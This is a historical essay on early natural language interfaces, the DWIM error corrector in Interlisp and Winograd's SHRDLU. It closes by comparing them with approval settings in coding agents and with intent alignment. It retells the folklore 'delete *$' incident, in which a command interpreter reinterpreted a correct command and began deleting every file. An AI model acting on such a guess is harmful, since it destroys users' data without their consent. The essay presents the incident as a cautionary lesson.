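# What early natural language interfaces taught about turning requests into actions, 1966–1995

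## What natural language interfaces were built to do

A natural language interface is a program that turns requests in ordinary language, such as English, into operations of a computer system. It may search a database, change the stored data, send a command to an operating system or move a simulated robot. Most of these programs answered questions about the contents of databases. One of the earliest, BASEBALL, answered questions about American League games in 1961. Prototypes multiplied in the 1970s, research peaked in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 the number of papers had fallen noticeably.

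### Who wanted them

Most people who needed information from early databases could not retrieve it themselves. An expert programmer had to write a special program to fetch the data, and needed to know both its structure and many tricks for navigating it (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, 1995). Codd's relational model of the 1970s made retrieval simpler by keeping all the data in tables. Formal query languages such as SQL then let users describe the data they wanted without specifying how to find it.

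Query languages still required users to learn a formal notation. In one of them, ISBL, a request for the names of members with negative balances reads `LIST MEMBERS: BALANCE < 0 , NAME`. *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, Paris's survey of question-answering programs, reports that occasional users often found such languages painful and tedious to learn. These users also had to know what the database contained and how its designers had organised it.

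In *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965), William Watt of the US National Bureau of Standards had in mind users who had reached a point in their careers where they could not take time off to learn a programming language. Mathematicians, he wrote, could give their instructions perfectly well in the programming language ALGOL. Woods (1973) made a similar case for LUNAR, a system that turned geologists' questions about moon rocks into database searches. He expected that scientists would soon have to remember the conventions of many different computer systems, and he proposed adapting the machine to English instead. For the US military, the research institute SRI International worked from 1976 on giving "nontechnicians" easy access to complex databases spread over several computers, as Moore and Sagalowicz reported to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

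These projects aimed to let people use computers without an intermediary. Tennant's *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (1980) describes the intended user as a scientist, engineer or manager who needs information and tries to get it in person. Tennant thought a secretary sent to the terminal with the same question would do worse, because someone who knows the subject can rephrase a failed request from more points of view.

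Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural language interfaces to databases*, argue that hiding the structure of the database from users is a larger benefit than sparing them the awkward notation of SQL. Their example is "Who teaches Smith mathematics?", put to a university database that records which lecturer gives each course and which students take it, but not who teaches whom. The interface has to turn "teaches" into a query that links several tables, and it also has to treat the courses called "Basic Maths" and "Algebra" as mathematics.

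An experiment that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe gives this argument modest support. Fifty-five people, from novices to programmers, received training in SQL, a graphical interface and a natural language interface, then tried to answer questions with each. None of the three was best overall. The natural language interface seemed to do better on queries that combined data from many tables and on queries unlike those in the training.

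### From sentence to action

Suppose that a database holds the following table and a user types "What is the capital of Italy?"

| Country | Capital | Language |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | French |
| Italy | Rome | Italian |

A typical interface of the 1980s worked in stages. First a parser analysed the grammar of the sentence and produced a tree showing which words belong together, here that "of Italy" belongs to "the capital". A second component, the semantic interpreter, looked up the meaning of each word in a dictionary and combined the meanings according to the tree. The dictionary entry for "capital" might be `capital_of(Capital, Country)`, a relation between two things. The result was a meaning representation, the formal expression into which the system translates a sentence before it executes anything:

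```
answer([Capital]) :- capital_of(Capital, italy).
```

This amounts to an instruction to find every value of `Capital` that is the capital of Italy. It mentions no tables or columns. A third component held a list connecting each relation to the place where the database stored it, and used that list to write the query:

```
SELECT capital FROM countries_table WHERE country = 'Italy'
```

The database system ran the query and returned "Rome", and a last component put the result into a readable reply.

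Longer questions work the same way, with each content word adding a condition. The system Masque turned "What is the capital of each country bordering Greece?" into three conditions: something is a country, it borders Greece, and it has a certain capital. All three conditions share a variable that stands for the country.

Translating requests into a meaning representation first let programmers move the interface to a different database system by rewriting only the component that generated queries. They could also attach the same language component to something other than a database. Systems divided the work in different ways. SRI's LADDER placed three layers in series between the user and the databases, as Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues (1978) explain in *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data*. LUNAR represented meanings as procedures that the computer could run. A command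 can follow the same route as a question up to the point of execution, but a mistranslated command may change something rather than just produce a wrong answer.

Some early systems skipped most of these stages and matched keywords. For example, a rule might print the capital from a country's row whenever the word "capital" comes before that country's name. This rule handles both "Print the capital of Italy" and "Could you please tell me what is the capital of Italy?" It can also go badly wrong, because nothing checks how the words relate to each other. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cite a system that received the request "titles of employees in los angeles" and printed the state where each employee worked, because it had matched "in" to the postal code for Indiana.

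Grammars gave more control, and there were two kinds. A syntactic grammar uses the categories of school grammar, such as noun phrase and verb phrase. Its rules carry over from one subject to another, but a grammar that accepts "which rock contains magnesium" will also accept "which rock contains light". A semantic grammar replaces nouns and verbs with categories from the subject matter, such as specimen, substance and radiation, and allows only a substance after "contains". Burton, in *Semantic grammar*, presented the method as an engineering technique for limited domains and made no claim to advance the theory of language. A semantic grammar for moon rocks was useless for salaries, so researchers gradually gave up the method once they wanted interfaces that they could move between subjects.

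### Four kinds of ambiguity

A formal query has one meaning, and an English sentence often has several. The interface has to pick one of them or ask.

Natural language interfaces had to decide which part of a sentence a descriptive phrase belongs to, a problem called modifier attachment. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", a person sees at once that the employees hold the licences. A parser also finds a structure in which the company holds one, and grammar alone gives no reason to reject it. If the phrase were "with an export licence", the company would be the better choice. Masque could settle such cases with a small model of the world, in which only persons have driving licences and companies are not persons. Another system used a cruder rule for clauses beginning with words such as "whose", attaching them to the nearest candidate. In the driving licence example,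 that rule would wrongly choose the company. Some requests, such as "List all employees in the division making shoes", remain ambiguous because either the division or the employees may be making the shoes. The system can then only print both answers or open a clarification dialogue, in which it asks the user what the request means before acting.

Words such as "every" and "some" cause a different difficulty, known as quantifier scope. "Has every student taken some course?" can mean either of the following, where *s* stands for a student and *c* for a course:

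- ∀*s* ∃*c* taken(*s*, *c*): for each student there is some course, possibly a different one, that the student has taken.
- ∃*c* ∀*s* taken(*s*, *c*): there is a single course that all the students have taken.

If Ann has taken only algebra and Ben only logic, the answer is yes on the first reading and no on the second. A common rule of thumb is to interpret quantifiers in the order they appear, which favours the first reading here. This is only a preference, and a user who meant the second reading would get an unqualified but wrong "yes".

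The word "and" often means "or". Someone who asks for "all applicants who live in California and Arizona" wants residents of either state, since people do not normally live in both. The system EUFID detected cases where the literal reading was impossible and replaced the "and". This check does not help with "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?", where both readings make sense. The commercial system Parlance dealt with one such case by printing both results. Asked for the average salary of Black and Hispanic employees, it gave a figure for each group ($42,481.81 and $45,230.00) and then one for the two combined ($43,790.47).

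Pronouns depend on what came before. A simple way to interpret them is to keep a list of everything mentioned so far and choose the most recent item that fits, so that "him" cannot refer to a project. When a user of the system ASK had asked whether there was a ship with an unknown destination and then typed "What is it?", ASK printed the question again with "the ship whose destination is unknown" in place of "it" before giving the ship's name. This is a restatement, which shows the system's interpretation of a request in its own wording so that the user can check it.

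Such safeguards exist because a wrong choice may go unnoticed. The system selects one reading, runs a valid query and prints a plausible list, and the user cannot easily see that the list answers a different question. With an error message, the user would at least know to try again. Misinterpretation here means responding to a request other than the one the user meant, without any sign of trouble.

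### Coverage and habitability

Even an unambiguous request may fall outside a system's conceptual coverage or its linguistic coverage. These terms come from Tennant, who tested a system called PLANES on questions about the flights and maintenance of naval aircraft. Conceptual coverage is the range of things a system can represent or do, however the user words the request. Linguistic coverage is the range of wordings it can interpret. For example, a particular aircraft in the database is part of the conceptual coverage, while the ability to recognise that aircraft in "plane 3", "the Skyhawk", "the repaired one" and "it" is part of the linguistic coverage.

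The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure call for opposite responses. One of Tennant's users asked whether the number of mechanics had stayed the same from year to year. PLANES had no data on mechanics, so no rewording could have helped. Systems of the time typically answered any failure with a request to rephrase, which misled users when the system had no data on the subject. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe people repeatedly rephrasing questions about salaries for a system that held no salaries. They also describe people giving up on questions that the system could have answered if they had been worded differently.

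Users also could not easily work out the limits from experience. Masque accepted "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". Unlike a form or menu, which shows what it offers, an interface that uses fluent English appears to offer much more than it does. Copestake and Sparck Jones note that the obvious way to think of something that accepts English is as an intelligent, rational agent. Hendrix (1982), in *Natural Language Interface*, attributed the difficulty largely to the level of abstraction. "What were our sales in May?" is easy to provide for, while a question that needs abstract reasoning about the same data is far harder.

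Habitability is how easily people can express what they need within the language a system accepts. The usual reference is Watt's *Habitability* (1968), which defines a habitable language as one whose users can express themselves "without straying over the language's boundaries into unallowed sentences". Watt had already used the word in his 1965 paper, where he compared the user to an American archaeologist talking to a French colleague who knows a little English. The American tries a simple sentence, finds that it works, and moves on to similar ones. Eventually he uses one his colleague doesn't understand, because every sentence he thinks of is good English and nothing shows him where his colleague's English ends.

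Watt called this process extrapolation. A user whose system has accepted "Is a neuron here?" will naturally try "Is there a neuron here?" or "Are there any neurons here?", and may then ask about another type of cell. He argued that people find it easier to stay within ALGOL because they are more cautious when inventing expressions in a foreign language than when varying their own. He proposed predicting the most likely extrapolations and building them into the grammar, so that a grammar that accepted one sentence would also accept close variants. But by 1968 he was writing that a subset containing every English sentence appropriate to a subject would be impossibly large, and that designers would have to reduce it without making it uninhabitable.

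This argument was plausible, but Watt acknowledged in 1965 that he knew of no experiment that had tested it. Measurements came later, when researchers tried PLANES and LADDER on people who had not built them. Watt also predicted that if nobody could make such partial grammars habitable, they would end up as "curiosities". Thirty years later Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still treated natural language interfaces as "research or exotic systems", although they attributed this partly to the success of graphical and form-based alternatives.

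### Trying and succeeding

Researchers on present-day AI assistants also use the term "intent alignment", which the builders of these systems did not have. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants it to do. The definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), published 45 years after Woods's paper on LUNAR, calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The post uses only the word "aligned", but Christiano gave the same definition under the name "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

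Christiano's definition of alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how competently it does it. He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant is still aligned if they misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect, meaning a change nobody asked for that they make while carrying out the request. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A is mistaken about H's wishes but is still trying to satisfy them. Better knowledge would make A a better assistant but, on this definition, not a more aligned one. Christiano acknowledges that others define alignment more broadly, and that it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system.

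That last doubt is nearly decisive for the early interfaces. Christiano remarks that alignment becomes hard to talk about when capabilities are very low, and saying that a program was trying to do something explains little when it mistook the word "in" for Indiana. The program failed to interpret the request correctly. The early cases are therefore mainly evidence about competence, which the definition of alignment sets aside.

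They do bear on one decision Christiano discusses, which is whether A should ask H about apples and oranges before going to the shop. He thinks A should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the question would be. A designer had to make the same judgement in advance, for every user, about whether a system should ask when it found two readings of "the division making shoes".

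## DWIM, a command interpreter that corrected its users' errors

Warren Teitelman's DWIM facility, short for "Do What I Mean", corrected mistakes in code and commands that programmers typed in the programming language Lisp. It accepted no English, but Teitelman still had to decide when it should ask the user and when it should go ahead. DWIM was part of BBN Lisp, which the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman distributed to AI laboratories, and of its successor, Interlisp. Teitelman's memoir, *History of Interlisp* (2008), dates DWIM to 1970, while the Interlisp manual's *Background and Acknowledgements* gives 1968.

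A Lisp expression has at most one literal meaning. When it had none, the system could stop and report an error, or it could run what the programmer had probably meant to type. Teitelman had preferred the second option since 1960, when a FORTRAN compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He thought that if the compiler could recognize the misspelling, it should have accepted the word and continued. He got the idea for DWIM one night while using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. A competent Lisp programmer watching him would have understood what he meant despite the typing errors, even without knowing what his program was for.

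The "what I mean" in DWIM's name therefore referred only to what users had meant to type, which the program tried to recover. It had no representation of what they wanted to achieve, and in *Automated programmering* (1972), Teitelman left the problem of representing that intent to later versions.

### One correction, step by step

Lisp puts the name of an operation before the things it applies to, so `(PLUS 1 2)` means 1 + 2. *DWIM*, a chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, follows a user who writes a function called `FACT` to compute factorials and makes several typing errors in it. One of them is `ITIMS` for `ITIMES`, the function that multiplies. The user then types `FACT(3)`, and the correction of `ITIMS` goes as follows:

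1. The interpreter reaches `ITIMS` and finds no function with that name. Normally it would report an error. With DWIM switched on, it calls DWIM first.
2. DWIM checks for a series of specific mistakes, such as a 9 or a 0 where the user failed to press the shift key for a bracket. None of these applies, so it turns to spelling.
3. It takes its candidates from a list of function names. The list starts with common Lisp functions, and the system adds the names of functions that the user defines, edits or calls.
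4. It compares `ITIMS` with the names on the list and looks for a single closest match that is close enough.
5. It finds `ITIMES`, prints `ITIMS [IN FACT] -> ITIMES`, and either makes the change or waits for approval.
6. Once it has made the change, the computation continues from the same point as if no error had occurred. DWIM also repairs the stored definition of `FACT`, so the error does not come back.

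After the other corrections, the computer prints 6, which is the factorial of 3.

The score in the fourth step is simple:

closeness = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

`ITIMS` lacks one of the six letters of `ITIMES`, which gives a closeness of 1 − 1/6, or 83%. DWIM normally required at least 70%, so it allowed one wrong letter in a four-letter word (75%) but not in a three-letter word (67%). It did not count some common slips as disagreements, including doubled letters and, if the word contained no other error, two letters in the wrong order. `NAD` therefore matched `AND` perfectly. If two candidates were equally close, DWIM chose neither. `CONZ` is one letter away from both `CONS` and `COND`, so the user got the ordinary error.

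DWIM relied heavily on context to keep the list of candidate corrections short. When Teitelman's example program contained the unknown variable `NN`, DWIM looked at the variables of the function in which the error had occurred, found `N`, and proposed it. When the user typed `FATC` shortly after defining `FACT`, the new name was already on the list. The system dropped names that had gone unused for a while, but it kept any name that it had once supplied as a correction. Teitelman measured one of his own long sessions and found that each call to the spelling corrector compared only about five words, although the lists typically held 20 to 50.

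### When DWIM needed approval

Users could run DWIM in either CAUTIOUS or TRUSTING mode, and Interlisp started in CAUTIOUS. According to the manual, DWIM's behavior also depended on whether the user had just typed an expression for immediate execution or the code was stored in a function.

| Error | CAUTIOUS mode | TRUSTING mode |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling in a typed command | Corrects and reports | Corrects and reports |
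| Misspelling in a stored function | Asks first | Corrects and reports |
| 9 or 0 for a bracket in a stored function | Asks first | Asks first |

The stricter treatment of stored functions makes sense, because correcting one changes the user's program and affects every later run. For typed commands, DWIM printed only an equals sign and the corrected word, such as `=DEFINE`, and then ran the command. This was a restatement in the sense used for ASK, but it appeared as the command ran, so a user who disagreed had to interrupt.

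If a user did not answer a question, DWIM waited a set number of seconds, or three times as long for bracket errors, and then by default proceeded as if the user had agreed. Users who wanted time to think could press the space bar to make it wait indefinitely. They could also change the default answer for spelling corrections to No. Teitelman remembered a different rule, in which the default was Yes or No depending on how close the match was, and very close matches needed no approval.

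DWIM treated silence as consent so that long-running programs could continue while the user was away. Teitelman describes users who started a computation, went for coffee, and came back to find it finished with several corrections made. If DWIM had waited for their approval, the computation would have stopped at the first misspelling.

DWIM detected some bracket errors only after Lisp had evaluated part of an expression and discarded the result. To continue, DWIM had to evaluate that part again, which was not always safe. It therefore asked `OK TO REEVALUATE` unless every function involved was on a list of functions that were safe to repeat.

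### Why wrong guesses were cheap

Interlisp's designers could let DWIM correct errors freely because users could reverse its corrections. Another part of the system, the programmer's assistant, kept a history list of what the user had typed, the results, and the changes each command had made. Before an undoable operation altered a list or a variable, it saved the old contents. Typing `UNDO` restored them, and it also worked on all of DWIM's corrections.

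Teitelman's example is a user who removes a property from every member of the list `ELTS` and then realises that the list should have been `ELEMENTS`. DWIM could not have helped, because `ELTS` was a real list and the command was valid. With the history list, the user could type `UNDO`, then `USE ELEMENTS FOR ELTS`, and the assistant would run the command again with the right name. Users could also undo a single earlier command without losing the work they had done since.

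Undo was limited because the history list discarded its oldest entries. Saving the old contents also took time and memory, so programmers could choose faster versions of functions that saved nothing. The assistant always used the undoable versions for commands typed at the keyboard, where the extra time and memory rarely mattered. If a command accumulated too much undo information, the assistant interrupted it and prompted the user to choose whether to continue saving.

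The manual defends DWIM by arguing that even when it is wrong, "no harm is done", because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user can interrupt the computation, undo the correction and make the right one. The manual allows one exception, in which a mistaken correction starts a destructive computation and information is lost before the user can interrupt. The *DWIM* chapter of the 1983 manual puts this exception in a footnote and adds that no such incident had yet occurred. The later Interlisp-D manual moves it into the main text and omits a sentence praising DWIM's "benign quality".

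### "delete *$"

The best-known story about DWIM concerns this exception. It should be read as hacker lore, since it comes from the Jargon File, a collection of hacker slang whose 1992 edition describes its subject as "tradition, folklore, and humor". According to the version reproduced in the *DWIM* entry of the online dictionary FOLDOC, Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre where he worked after leaving Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The text editor there named backup files by adding `$` to the original name. A colleague who wanted to free disk space typed `delete *$` to delete every file whose name ended in `$`.

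There were no backup files, so the interpreter reported that it had not found `*$` and was assuming he meant `delete *`. It then began to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after about half a dozen files.

The story is consistent with the manual's claim of a clean record, because the manual is about Lisp errors and the accident happened in a different program. Even if the accident didn't happen as told, the story shows why a rule that works for function names fails for deletion.

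The colleague's command was correct, and the interpreter should have deleted nothing. Instead, it treated the empty search result as evidence of a typing error. A call to a function that does not exist is almost certainly a mistake, since nobody makes one on purpose, but it is normal for a search for backup files to find none.

Interlisp had already taken a milder version of this step. In the manual's example, the user asks to see the definition of `FACCT`, which has none. The printing function would normally report that and finish. Lisp did not treat this as an error, but it was "obviously not what you meant", so the designers had the printing function call the spelling corrector as well. If the corrector guesses wrong, the user sees the wrong definition and asks again.

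The other difference is how long a wrong guess takes to repair. If a correct guess saves the user 10 seconds compared with stopping, and 99 guesses in 100 are correct, then guessing without asking saves time on average as long as a wrong guess takes less than 99 × 10 seconds, or about 16 minutes, to repair. Undoing a wrong function name takes a few seconds, but replacing deleted files may take days, if it is possible at all. DWIM's closeness score doesn't account for this time, because it measures only how similar two names are. `*$` and `*` differ by one character, but the first selects the backups and the second selects every file.

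Ivor Durham, David Lamb and James Saxe (1983), in *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces*, worked out a rule that does take into account the harm a wrong correction could do. They had added a spelling corrector to RdMail, an electronic mail program at Carnegie Mellon University. In their invented example of the danger, a user types `overwite`. The obvious correction is `Overwrite`, which permanently removes deleted messages, but the user meant `dover wite`, a command to print a file called WITE on a printer called Dover.

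Asking for confirmation does not fully solve this. Users who are used to pressing return to accept defaults will accept this one too, so Durham and colleagues argue that the default answer should be No. DWIM defaulted to Yes, and changing the default to No means extra typing for someone who only wanted `Help`. As a compromise, they suggest assuming a correction is right when its consequences are reversible and asking when they are not. RdMail used a simple form of this rule. It corrected its main commands without asking, since all of their actions were either reversible or separately confirmed, but it asked before running another program under a corrected name.

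They also collected figures, whereas Teitelman gave none for his claim that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error." Over 41 days, RdMail failed to identify 2,527 of the 455,811 keywords it processed. The corrector, which asked for confirmation every time during the trial, resolved 27% of these failures. When it offered one or more spelling corrections, users accepted one only 66% of the time. Some of the refusals were probably accidents, and a few users were deliberately testing the corrector. RdMail also used a different algorithm from DWIM's, so the 66% figure does not apply directly to DWIM. Still, it suggests that the nearest known word is often not the one the user wanted.

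After the trial, some users repeatedly asked for a way to turn off the warnings that appeared before irreversible actions, and the maintainers provided one. Durham and colleagues point out that these users then had no protection if the corrector turned a typing error into a valid, irreversible command.

### Whose errors DWIM corrected

According to the Jargon File, Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected those of people who typed differently. Some of them said DWIM stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". The memoir partly supports this complaint, since the idea came from his own mistakes on one faulty teletype, and Teitelman calls DWIM "in some cases, reviled".

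DWIM could adapt to different users' habits. It drew its lists of candidates from each user's own work. A setting for fast typists made the corrector ignore letters in the wrong order even when the word contained another error. With that setting, `IPULX` was 80% close to `IPLUS` and qualified for correction. Without it, the score was 60%. Users could also specify which keys carried the brackets on their terminals. In the manual's *Introduction*, Russell and Sheil (1983) present such settings as the way to accommodate programmers' different preferences for how their tools behave. They concede that the number of settings made Interlisp complicated and better suited to experts than to casual users. Newcomers were therefore the least likely to know which setting to change when DWIM handled their errors badly.

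Teitelman's usage figures do not settle the matter, because he counted DWIM's corrections but did not report how many were wrong. The figures came from eleven series of sessions by eight users, most of whom did not know he was collecting them and so had no reason to behave differently.

DWIM also drew complaints unrelated to typing style, because it sometimes found a meaning for input that should have produced an error. *Medley Forgiveness*, a chapter of the primer Medley for the Novice, warns that if a user misuses a function called `MY-FUNCTION`, DWIM may treat the hyphen as a minus sign and try to subtract `FUNCTION` from `MY`. A Xerox bug report that Sannella submitted in 1984, *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands*, rates that fault as "Annoying" and its frequency as "Everytime".

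The textbook *Lisp in Small Pieces*, quoted by Daly (2023) in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, makes a more general objection. It says that extending Lisp to accept forms such as `(1 + 2)`, which DWIM could already repair, is dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. This is a fair objection for programs that people keep and share, but a weaker one for a command that someone types once and whose result they see immediately.

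In *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), Teitelman and his colleague Larry Masinter defended DWIM as more than a spelling corrector. They described it as a philosophy of interface design, under which a system should "make reasonable interpretations when given unrecognized input", and grouped it with Interlisp's practice of letting users leave out details and filling in sensible values. This principle covers most of what DWIM did in Lisp, but it applies only to input the system does not recognize. It therefore does not cover the accident at PARC, where the system could have carried out `delete *$` as written.

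Ten years later Masinter was less confident. In a 1991 contribution to the online discussion *Graphical user interfaces*, he wrote that DWIM had "seemed like a good idea" at the time but had since "fallen into disrepute," and that no programming system of the day would have the audacity to guess what a programmer had meant.

### Approval settings in coding agents

Guessing what a programmer meant is now routine. Coding agents are programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands for the user, and their approval settings resemble DWIM's two modes. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before editing a file or running a command that might change something. Users could approve an action once, allow particular commands from then on, accept all file edits, or turn the checks off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. When the agent did ask, it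 waited for an answer and did not treat silence as a Yes.

These settings depend mainly on the type of action, as Durham and colleagues recommended, whereas DWIM's depended mainly on the type of error and where it occurred. They protect better against a case like `delete *$` but less well against an ordinary misreading, because an agent with permission to edit files can misunderstand a request and make the wrong edits without asking first. DWIM at least reported nearly every correction it made, but a language model interprets the whole request at once and may have no separate correction to report.

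A language model also has no equivalent of the Lisp error that triggered DWIM's corrections. Every instruction to a model needs some interpretation, even one that makes sense as written, so developers have had to give general guidance on how far to depart from the wording. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, asks them to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, tells them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

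Guidance of this kind alone does not separate DWIM's successes from its failures. A literal reading was wrong for `FACCT` and right for `delete *$`, though the user's words led to an empty result in both cases. Anthropic's constitution also calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then, and this does separate the two cases. For long tasks, where waiting for a reply can take a lot of time, it suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible and keep working in the meantime. Teitelman's users had much the same arrangement when they went for coffee, as long as `UNDO` could reverse the changes.

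## SHRDLU, a program that obeyed English commands about toy blocks

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that took typed English commands and carried them out with a simulated robot arm. It became known as SHRDLU, the name he gave the robot. Unlike DWIM, which did not represent what its users wanted to achieve, SHRDLU made a plan for each command, recorded the goals behind its movements, and answered questions about them.

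The robot had a single hand and existed only as a picture on a display screen, where it worked at a table that held a box and several blocks and pyramids. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explains that he could not study language separately from knowledge, because people use everything they know when they interpret a sentence. He thought it would be "folly" to try to give a program all of a person's knowledge, so he gave it thorough knowledge of "a tiny bit of the world" instead. With a vocabulary of 200 words, the program took between 5 and 20 seconds to respond to a sentence.

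### One command, step by step

The dialogue that Winograd published begins with "pick up a big red block". His thesis, Winograd (1971), *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding*, describes the programs that handled such a command:

1. **Grammar.** The parser recognises a command with the noun group "a big red block". It hands each noun group to a semantic program as soon as it has found one, so a phrase that makes no sense can send the parser back before it reaches the end of the sentence.
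2. **Meaning.** The semantic program starts with the noun and works leftwards. "Block" supplies the condition that the object is a block, "red" adds a colour, and "big" adds a size. Working in this order allows the meaning of an adjective to depend on the words after it, since a big flea is still smaller than a little elephant.
3. **Search.** If the user had written "the", the program would have identified the object at this point. After "a", it passes on the description and lets the procedure for picking things up choose a block. That procedure can ask for a block that is near the hand or has nothing on top, and it drops such preferences if no block satisfies them. The scene contained only one large red block, and a green block was standing on it.
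4. **Planning.** The program works backwards from the goal to the movements that will achieve it.
5. **Execution.** The arm moves on the screen, and the program prints "OK".

The plan for this command includes the following goals, each of which serves the one above it:

```
PICKUP the big red block
  GRASP the big red block
    CLEARTOP the big red block
      GET-RID-OF the green block
        PUTON the green block, the table
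```

The procedure for `GRASP` first checks that the hand is empty and can hold the object. It then sets the goal `CLEARTOP`, whose procedure gets rid of anything on top of the block. To move the green block off the red one and onto the table, the program must find a large enough space and grasp the green block, so `GRASP` calls itself. Once the red block is clear, the hand can move to it, grasp it and lift it.

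The program moved the green block without being told to, because carrying out the command required it, and the user could watch it happen. The program planned the whole sequence before moving anything. If the place it had chosen for the green block got in the way of a later step, it could go back and choose another, and the user would never see the abandoned plan.

### Using the scene and the conversation

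Later in the dialogue, the user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The modifier attachment is ambiguous. The command could mean to put a blue pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or to put the blue pyramid onto a block that is in the box. SHRDLU first searched the scene for a blue pyramid on a block and found none. Its noun-group program returned the failure to the parser, which tried the other grouping.

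Masque resolved the driving licence example using the general fact that companies are not people. SHRDLU also used facts about where the blocks were at that moment, so the same sentence could mean something different after a few moves.

SHRDLU used the earlier conversation in a similar way. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid", the scene contained three pyramids, and the program replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. Two sentences later, it told the user that the box contained the blue pyramid and the blue block. When the user then asked what "the pyramid" was supported by, the program took the phrase to mean the blue pyramid and answered.

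To work out which objects a phrase referred to, SHRDLU labelled facts with the number of the sentence in which it had used them. If a phrase such as "the two red blocks" matched too many objects, the program considered only those mentioned in the current or previous sentence. If that left too few, it looked back one sentence further, and so on. It gave up if the number of matches jumped from too few to too many.

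To decide what "it" referred to, the program gave each candidate a plausibility score. The subject of the previous sentence scored higher than its grammatical object, and a candidate mentioned only inside a longer phrase scored lower. Whatever the previous sentence was mainly asking about received an extra 200 points. Winograd calls these values "fairly arbitrary but hopefully useful".

The program also took 500 points off any reading in which the user would be asking for something they had just been told. For instance, after it answered a question with "the green pyramid", the user asked "what color is it?" The program therefore chose a different object, printed that it took "it" to mean "the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports", and answered "red".

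### When SHRDLU asked the user

When the user asked "how many things are on top of green cubes?", SHRDLU asked them to clarify what "on" meant. Its dictionary entry for the word had two relevant senses, "directly on the surface" and anywhere above. The entry gave the second sense 200 more points than the first, but that difference was too small for the program to choose without asking. It printed both senses as a numbered list, and the user typed the number of the one they meant.

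When a question had more than one interpretation, SHRDLU first worked out the answer under the most plausible one. If that interpretation was more plausible than the next by a large enough margin, the program gave that answer. Users could set the margin through a parameter called `TIMID`. Otherwise, the program worked out the answer under every interpretation and asked users which one they meant only if the answers differed. If three things were on the green cubes under either sense of "on", for example, it did not need to ask which sense the user meant.

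This rule is sensible for questions, because finding an answer changes nothing and the program can safely try every interpretation. With a command, Winograd writes, the program tried to carry out the most plausible interpretation first and, if that failed, tried the next until one worked. It did not always guess, since elsewhere he gives the wording of a question the program could print when the word "it" in a command was unclear. Still, the program handled ambiguity more carefully in questions than in commands, although in the preface to his thesis Winograd imagines computers that ask for more information before acting on unclear instructions.

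The command interpreter in the `delete *$` story also tried the next interpretation after a failure, which is how it went wrong. In SHRDLU's world, the same policy would at worst leave a block in the wrong place.

### "Why did you do that?"

The best-known part of the dialogue is a series of questions about the robot's reasons. The user had asked for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. To build it, the program had to take a small green pyramid off the red cube. The user later asked why it had picked up the pyramid, and then asked for the reason behind each answer. The program's successive answers were to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green cube, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

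While SHRDLU carried out a plan, it stored the more important steps as events. Each event had a name, a start and end time, and a reason, which was the nearest stored goal above it. To answer "why", the program went up the list of goals. If a goal came directly from the user's sentence, its reason was a special symbol, which the program translated as "because you asked me to". To answer "how", it went down the list and described the steps that had served the goal.

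SHRDLU's explanations of its movements were accurate because it read them from a record of the goals that had produced those movements, but they did not go beyond that record. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, the program replied that it didn't know. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it failed because its procedures made this impossible. It could not inspect those procedures to answer the user's question.

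The record also let the program detect one kind of false presumption, a mistaken belief without which the user's question would not be worth asking. When the user asked why it had dropped a block it had never dropped, it replied that it could not explain "a non-existent event".

### Why this worked with blocks

SHRDLU started with a complete list of the objects in its world, including their sizes, shapes, colours and positions, and updated the list whenever something moved. It could therefore treat a failed search as proof that an object did not exist. When the user said that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, the program reconstructed the scene, counted the blocks, and replied that there had been only four.

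Winograd had also simplified the physics. Objects could not rotate, and each one rested on whatever was directly below its centre of gravity, so the program would not have recognised that a simple bridge has two supports. He says he designed this model more to give people many different things to say about it than to represent a robot realistically.

Mistakes were easy to correct because nothing in the scene could break or spill, and a user who disliked the result of a command could tell the robot to move the blocks again. This matters when a program decides what to do with objects the user didn't mention. Moving a green block to reach a red one is harmless on an otherwise empty table, but a robot that moves a full glass in the same way may cause damage that another command cannot repair.

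Each word's meaning was a procedure that Winograd had written or that the program had built from a user's definition. A cube was a block with equal sides. "Nice" meant that the user liked the object, so the program recorded "the blue pyramid is nice" as a fact about the user. Some procedures were more flexible. In "a big red block and a little one", the procedure for "one" looked for contrasting adjectives and treated the second object as a red block too. But the program could only choose between meanings that Winograd or a user had already defined.

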